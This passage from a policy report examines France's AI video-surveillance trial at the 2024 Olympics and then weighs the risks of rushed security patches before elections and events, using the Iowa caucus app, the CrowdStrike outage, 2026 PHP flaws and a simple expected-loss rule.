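The fixed date also left too little time to prepare. The government chose its suppliers in December 2023, so operators had about four months for their first tests before the Games. Technicians had adjusted many cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced operators to switch some off. Paris police commanders were reluctant to rely on an unfamiliar tool during the biggest operation of their careers, and told the committee that nobody changes proven methods for such an event.

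During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three successive nights. The police, who did not yet know the cause, considered using the camera-alert software to detect anyone approaching, but the law did not clearly allow it, and the paperwork and public notices would have taken too long. Officers identified the marten by watching the footage themselves.

The French trial gives clear answers to the three questions. Operators tested the software at real events, although in unusually well-guarded places. People checked the alerts, and RATP's 14 referrals suggest they did not follow the software blindly. The Games could have gone ahead without it. Dumortier, a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, notes that parliamentary reports and the evaluation committee agreed the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games (Dumortier, 2026).

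### Privacy objections and the case for the trial

The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net told the committee that the Games were a "pretext" for bringing an intrusive technology into French law. It feared that people would get used to the cameras, making it easier to introduce facial recognition later. It also argued that software that analyses people's silhouettes may use biometric data even if it never identifies anyone. The Human Rights League added that operators might start following the machine's instructions, and that authorities might replace officers on the ground with cameras.

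The state based its defence on the limits in the law, which left decisions to people and allowed the software to report only a few types of event. The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use and concluded that the trial, as carried out, did not violate civil liberties. But it acknowledged the risk of discrimination. For example, police could target homeless people by using the abandoned-object function to find people sitting still in a station.

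The safeguards did not always work well. The Paris police signed the authorisation for the start of the Olympics on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony, but did not publish it until five days later. The delay left less time to challenge it in court while a ruling could still matter. Many public notices were too small for passers-by to spot, and only 32 people viewed SNCF's web page about the trial.

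The committee also commissioned an online survey of 1,005 people in December 2024. Most respondents (81%) supported AI cameras that detect dangerous situations without identifying anyone, but 62% thought such cameras would make surveillance seem normal. Only about one in five said they knew exactly what the trial involved, so the support may partly reflect a general wish for security. More respondents chose extra police on the streets as their top priority for public safety (38%) than chose AI cameras (18%).

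### A temporary measure that came back

In February 2025, a report by the Sénat, the upper house of France's parliament, found the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. A report by the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, called the system an interesting tool but considered it too early to judge.

The government's supporters tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. The constitutional court struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling was procedural, so parliament remained free to try again.

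Parliament revived the trial in March 2026, in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. During the debate, a member responsible for the bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that France had had too little time to prepare before the Paris Games and risked repeating the mistake if it did not plan ahead. The new trial period ran until 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Winter Games begin.

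A public-order bill known as RIPOST then proposed to continue the trial until the end of 2030. It would also have extended the trial to buildings and other public places at particular risk, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. In *Amendement N° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued that evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective, and a committee accepted their proposal to delete the extension. Supporters responded with an Assemblée nationale amendment to restore the extension, saying that it kept strictly to the original purposes.

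The constitutional court upheld almost all of the RIPOST law that summer. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures adopted. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister behind the law, had told members of parliament in September 2024, when he was Paris police prefect, that he strongly favoured renewing the trial.

These developments support La Quadrature du Net's warning that a measure introduced for one event can outlast it. They do not show that facial recognition, a much larger change, will follow. Supporters reasonably argue that four months of preparation was too little to find out what the software could do. But more time will produce better evidence only if the next trial measures missed incidents as well as false alerts, and includes ordinary weeks with fewer police around.

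The Los Angeles Olympics open in July 2028. If the organisers want to use similar software, they should start adjusting it at the venues by July 2027, in rain and at night as well as in good weather. They could begin with large, thinly patrolled areas, where the French system was most useful, and leave out fire and fall detection unless newer software does much better in tests.

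## When does a rushed defence do more harm than good?

The organisers of the Los Angeles Olympics have time to test new software before they depend on it. An election office that learns of a dangerous flaw in its software two weeks before a vote has a harder choice. An untested fix may break the website that tells people where to vote, but if the office waits, an attacker may use the flaw to do the same or worse.

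A short test is usually worth the delay, unless an attack is likely in the next few days. Software failures can disrupt an election or event even when nobody attacks it. In 2020 a hastily built app delayed the results of the Iowa caucuses for days, and in 2024 a faulty security update disrupted the Paris Olympic organisers' computers a week before the opening ceremony.

### Less time to install a repair

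On the evening of 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, told users to prepare for an urgent patch and released it within hours. By then security companies were already seeing attempts to exploit the two flaws it fixed, some using tools written with AI's help, as Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. Many owners took their sites down until they could install the patch.

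AI had also helped to find the flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI and its partners then spent two months preparing repairs and temporary protections before the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that researchers using AI took two weeks to develop working attacks from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers.

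Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

The journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote that month that people were finding flaws at three times the previous year's pace, and that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days (McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). A negative figure means attackers, on average, start using a flaw before its patch comes out. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploits, and a few that attackers kept secret for months can lower it sharply. The figure is still a reason to search for intruders as well as install the patch, because a patch does not remove someone already inside.

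### The Iowa caucus app

The Iowa caucuses of 3 February 2020 opened that year's race for the Democratic presidential nomination. Voters in about 1,700 precincts stood in groups for their candidates, and a volunteer in each precinct reported the numbers to the state party. A small company called Shadow had built an app for these reports in about two months, and nobody had tested it across the whole state.

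Some volunteers could not install the app or log in. For those who could, the app recorded the figures correctly, but the party received only some of them because of a coding error. Volunteers then tried to phone in their results, and the lines jammed. Calls took longer because the party was collecting three sets of figures from each meeting for the first time, and pranksters who had found the number online rang it too.

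The party published its first results, from 62% of precincts, late the next afternoon. It finished publishing results on 6 February and certified the outcome on 29 February. Volunteers had kept paper records, so the party could check the figures. But the candidates had already left for New Hampshire, which voted on 11 February, and false claims of a rigged count had spread while people waited.

An audit commissioned by the state party partly blamed the national party, which had asked only weeks before the caucuses for an extra tool to copy the results into its own database. The audit found coding errors in that tool. The state party had taken a large risk for a modest gain, since volunteers could already report results by phone.

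The phone lines also show why a fallback needs enough capacity to handle a complete failure of the main system. If 1,700 volunteers each need a ten-minute call, 30 people answering phones will take more than nine hours, even without prank calls or breaks. A party that wants the results within three hours needs about 95 people.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small file to help the software recognise a new attack method. The file made the software look for 21 pieces of input when it had only 20, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. An error in the program that should have caught the mistake had let it through.

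CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again each time they restarted and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

The Paris Olympics were to open on 26 July. The organisers said the outage had affected their computer operations and delayed the arrival of some delegations, uniforms and accreditations. They switched to contingency plans, and ticketing and the torch relay continued. If the outage had happened a week later, they would have had hours instead of days to repair the computers.

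A change freeze at the organisers' own offices might not have kept the file out. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, but not these smaller files, which arrived automatically. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a few computers first. If it had stopped at 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000.

Shadow and CrowdStrike made ordinary programming mistakes, not AI errors, and more careful testing would probably have found both. The cases still matter for AI defences because such defences also tend to come from outside suppliers and arrive shortly before an event. AI software can also keep running while giving wrong answers, which makes some failures harder to spot. A crashed computer gets attention at once, but a chatbot that gives the wrong poll closing time may mislead voters all afternoon before anyone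 notices.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages in the two weeks after the midterms. The table gives the dates and official explanations collected by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, along with details of the flight stoppage from Rahmanan's *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (2026).

| Date | What stopped working | Official explanation |
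|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | US flight departures, for more than four hours | A contractor installed equipment that overloaded the air traffic network |
| 16 November | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's music and app stores | An internal update |
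| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. The air traffic failure, which involved no security patch, began while a contractor was installing a router in Arkansas. It spread to 17 of the country's 22 control centres while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

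The link to AI is clearest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the October PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA did not mention PHP or haste in its own statement, but staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance, so both accounts can be true. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agreed with Clayton. The network appeared to be working normally again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

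It is less clear that the NSA rushed. The outage came 27 days after the patch, which would have left time for testing. A source told Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026) that logging in put the most strain on the recovering network, so managers staggered employees' arrival times. An organisation can test a patch on a few machines and still miss a problem that appears only when thousands of people log in on the same morning, and an event's ticket gates could fail in the same way.

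*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner's office also attributed that week's bank outages to botched patches. JPMorgan blamed a software bug without saying where it came from. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by an Anthropic model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams could not always fully test every update, because there were so many and attackers could exploit known flaws.

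Steinhauer compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. He did not conclude that companies should patch less. His argument is good for a bank, which can patch its systems on a quiet Sunday night. It is weaker for an election office on Election Day, because taking systems offline for the day would do most of the damage an attacker would want.

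Installing a defence early gives staff more time to find faults, but they also need to stop making other changes afterwards, because two changes that work separately can still fail when combined. In Microsoft's outage, the network fix had been in use for months before a server upgrade revealed the defect.

### Rules that limit late changes

A change freeze is the simplest protection. The organiser lists the systems the event cannot run without, sets a date after which nobody may change them, and names the person who can approve exceptions. The list should include suppliers' systems and automatic updates, since a supplier's automatic update caused the CrowdStrike outage. It should also cover settings and data, because a wrong entry in a polling-place database can mislead as many people as a software fault.

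American voting machines face stricter rules. The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies a voting system after an accredited laboratory has tested it against national guidelines. States decide whether to require this certificate, and many also have their own approval process. A certificate applies to one exact version of the equipment and software, so even a small repair needs new approval.

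The commission has a quicker route for *de minimis* changes, which are too minor to affect how the system works or how reliable it is. The manufacturer describes the change, a laboratory reviews it and does any tests it considers necessary, and the commission decides whether to accept it without a full new certification. Since 2019 this route has been open to software as well as hardware. A small software change does not automatically qualify, because one altered line of code can affect how a machine counts votes.

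Getting a patch approved is only part of the delay. Before an election, local officials run marked test ballots through their scanners, compare the totals with the known answers and seal the machines. If they install a patch after that, they have to open the machines and test them again. At half an hour each, 500 scanners would take 250 hours of work.

These rules can leave a known flaw in place through an election. That is tolerable for scanners that count paper ballots, because officials can recount the paper by hand. The federal rules do not cover election offices' websites, email or voter registration databases, which attackers target more often. Officials can patch those at any time, so they have to set their own limits on when to do so.

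**Voter lists.** The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to finish any systematic programme to remove ineligible people from voter lists at least 90 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant by 5 August. After that date, officials may still correct individual records and remove people who ask to be taken off, have died, or have lost the right to vote because of a criminal conviction or mental incapacity.

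The limit applies however accurate the programme is, which matters as officials gain AI tools for comparing lists. Software that wrongly flags one eligible voter in every thousand would wrongly flag 5,000 people on a list of five million. In March, the state could write to them and restore those who replied, but in late October many would discover the mistake only at the polling place.

The Supreme Court gave federal judges a similar warning in *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), saying that court orders shortly before an election can confuse voters and discourage them from voting. Judges have since been reluctant to change election rules in the final weeks, even where the rules may be unlawful. Critics object that a state can exploit this reluctance by adopting a bad rule late. An intruder can similarly exploit a change freeze.

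### Weighing a late change

An organiser can compare the risks of acting and waiting with a simple rule. A change is worth making if

q · b · L > f · C

Here q is the chance of an attack that the change is meant to stop, L is the loss from a successful attack, and b is the share of that loss the change would prevent. f is the chance that the change fails, and C is the loss from that failure.

In this invented example, an election office is deciding whether to patch its voter look-up system. It sets the loss from a successful attack at 100 and measures other losses on the same scale. The chance of an attack is 2%, and the patch would prevent half the harm, so its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. If the patch breaks the system, the loss is 80.

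| Type of change | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Expected cost | Chance of attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 0.5% | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Untested | 3% | 80 | 2.4 | 4.8% |
| Untested, with rollback | 3% | 26 | 0.78 | 1.6% |

The office should install the patch if it has been tested, because the expected harm of 0.4 is then less than the benefit. It should not install the same patch untested, because the expected harm is then 2.4. The figures differ only because the office knows more about a tested patch.

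Suppose technicians can quickly roll back to the old version in three failures out of four, which reduces the harm from each of those failures from 80 to 8. The average harm per failure is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 80 = 26, and even the untested patch is worth installing. But the office needs to have practised the rollback, and it must work on machines that have crashed.

A manual fallback, such as printed voter lists, is well worth having because it limits the damage whatever causes the failure. If the lists reduce the loss from a failed patch from 80 to 16, the expected loss from installing the patch untested falls to 0.48. But if they also reduce the loss from an attacker shutting the system down by the same proportion, from 100 to 20, the expected benefit of the patch falls to 0.2, and the office should still avoid installing it untested.

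Testing a fix also leaves the flaw open during testing. Suppose the election is ten days away, testing takes two days, and the risk of attack is the same every day. Waiting for the test then loses a fifth of the fix's benefit. With these figures, the office should skip the test only if the chance of an attack is above 20%.

AI can shift the risk towards the first days after a patch comes out. If half the risk falls within the two days of testing, the threshold for skipping the test drops from 20% to 8%, or to 2.6% with the rollback described above. Practising rollback is therefore one of the best ways to prepare for a flaw that attackers may exploit quickly.

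### Why is the chance of attack so hard to estimate?

Expert opinion on the PHP flaws changed several times in a week. On 21 October, Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that experts believed that working attacks existed and that criminals were already using them. In the following days, two security companies withdrew claims that attacks had succeeded, and other experts played down the danger. By Sunday 25 October, several researchers had found ways to exploit the flaws.

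The next evening CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of exploited flaws and ordered civilian federal agencies to install the patch by Thursday. Greig (2026) explained in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that the agency counts failed attempts as exploitation. Companies had reported thousands of failed attempts, but nobody had confirmed a successful one. Owners had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet.

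An election office that waited four days to test the patch would therefore probably have been safe, but it could not have known that on 21 October. It also had to judge its own risk, which might differ from that of websites in general. Attackers choose their targets, and an election office is more attractive in late October than in March. Attacks on any one county are too rare for staff to calculate a rate from past years.

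People who estimate the chance of an attack may have a stake in the answer. A security vendor gains from alarm, and an official who approved a freeze may prefer to believe that nothing will happen. Staff can instead start by working out how likely an attack must be to justify the defence. If an untested patch is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is above 4.8%, they need only judge whether the real chance is clearly above or below that figure. If they can't tell, they should look for a less disruptive way to reduce the risk.

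The chance that a change will fail is easier to estimate, because staff can test the change. They need about 600 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that a fault affects fewer than one machine in 200. But a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashes nearly every computer it reaches, would show up in the first few trials.

### Preparing for late changes

Organisers can make fewer last-minute decisions by agreeing beforehand what may change at each stage. The periods below suit a large election or tournament and could be shorter for a small event.

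| Time before the event | Ordinary changes | Urgent security repairs | New AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three months | Allowed after normal tests | Install promptly | Try them at smaller events |
| Three months to three weeks | Release in stages | Release in stages over a few days | Use only those that passed a trial |
| The last three weeks | Frozen | Emergency route only | Advice to staff only |
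| The day itself | Frozen | Only if waiting is clearly worse | Advice to staff only |

Early trials are most useful when conditions resemble those of the event. A county can try a new look-up tool in a spring primary, and an Olympic organiser can use a test competition. Staff should deliberately cause a failure during the trial to learn how long a rollback takes and whether enough people are available to run the manual system.

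In a staged release, technicians install a change on a few machines, wait, and install it on more if nothing goes wrong. The first group should include each type of machine in use, but none that the event depends on. The wait must include a busy period.

The emergency route needs a named person, and a deputy, who can approve a repair at any hour. That person should first ask whether staff can block the attack without altering the system. On 21 October, the internet company Cloudflare introduced firewall rules that filtered out traffic aimed at the PHP flaws, which gave its customers time to patch. CISA said such firewalls may help temporarily. A filter can block real visitors by mistake, but technicians can usually switch it off faster than they can undo a patch.

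CISA advised owners who could not patch immediately to take their PHP systems offline. Doing this to a polling-place website in the last days of a campaign would cut voters off from it, just as a successful DDoS attack would. An election office can prepare a plain page in advance with opening hours, a phone number and a list of polling places, and host it on a separate service that does not use PHP, so that voters still have this information while the main site is down for repairs.

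An AI tool introduced during the freeze should only advise staff. It may suggest which reports to read first or draft a reply to a rumour, but it should not delete posts, block visitors, alter records or publish anything by itself. In the Paris surveillance trial, for example, operators checked each alert before anyone acted on it. If such a tool fails, staff can ignore it and carry on, so the failure does little harm, although false alarms take up time and tired people may accept bad advice.

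An office should also be wary of building its own voter chatbot in the last weeks, since a model used through a developer interface may lack the safeguards on the company's public website. AI companies can make some late changes with little risk. For example, OpenAI's image generator began drawing election fraud as cartoons in October, and the worst likely result for an honest user was an image in a style they didn't want.

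Staff can start relying on an advisory tool to make decisions without anyone planning it, for instance if they stop reading the reports it ranks lowest. Managers can check for this at a rehearsal by switching the tool off for an hour without warning and seeing whether the work continues.
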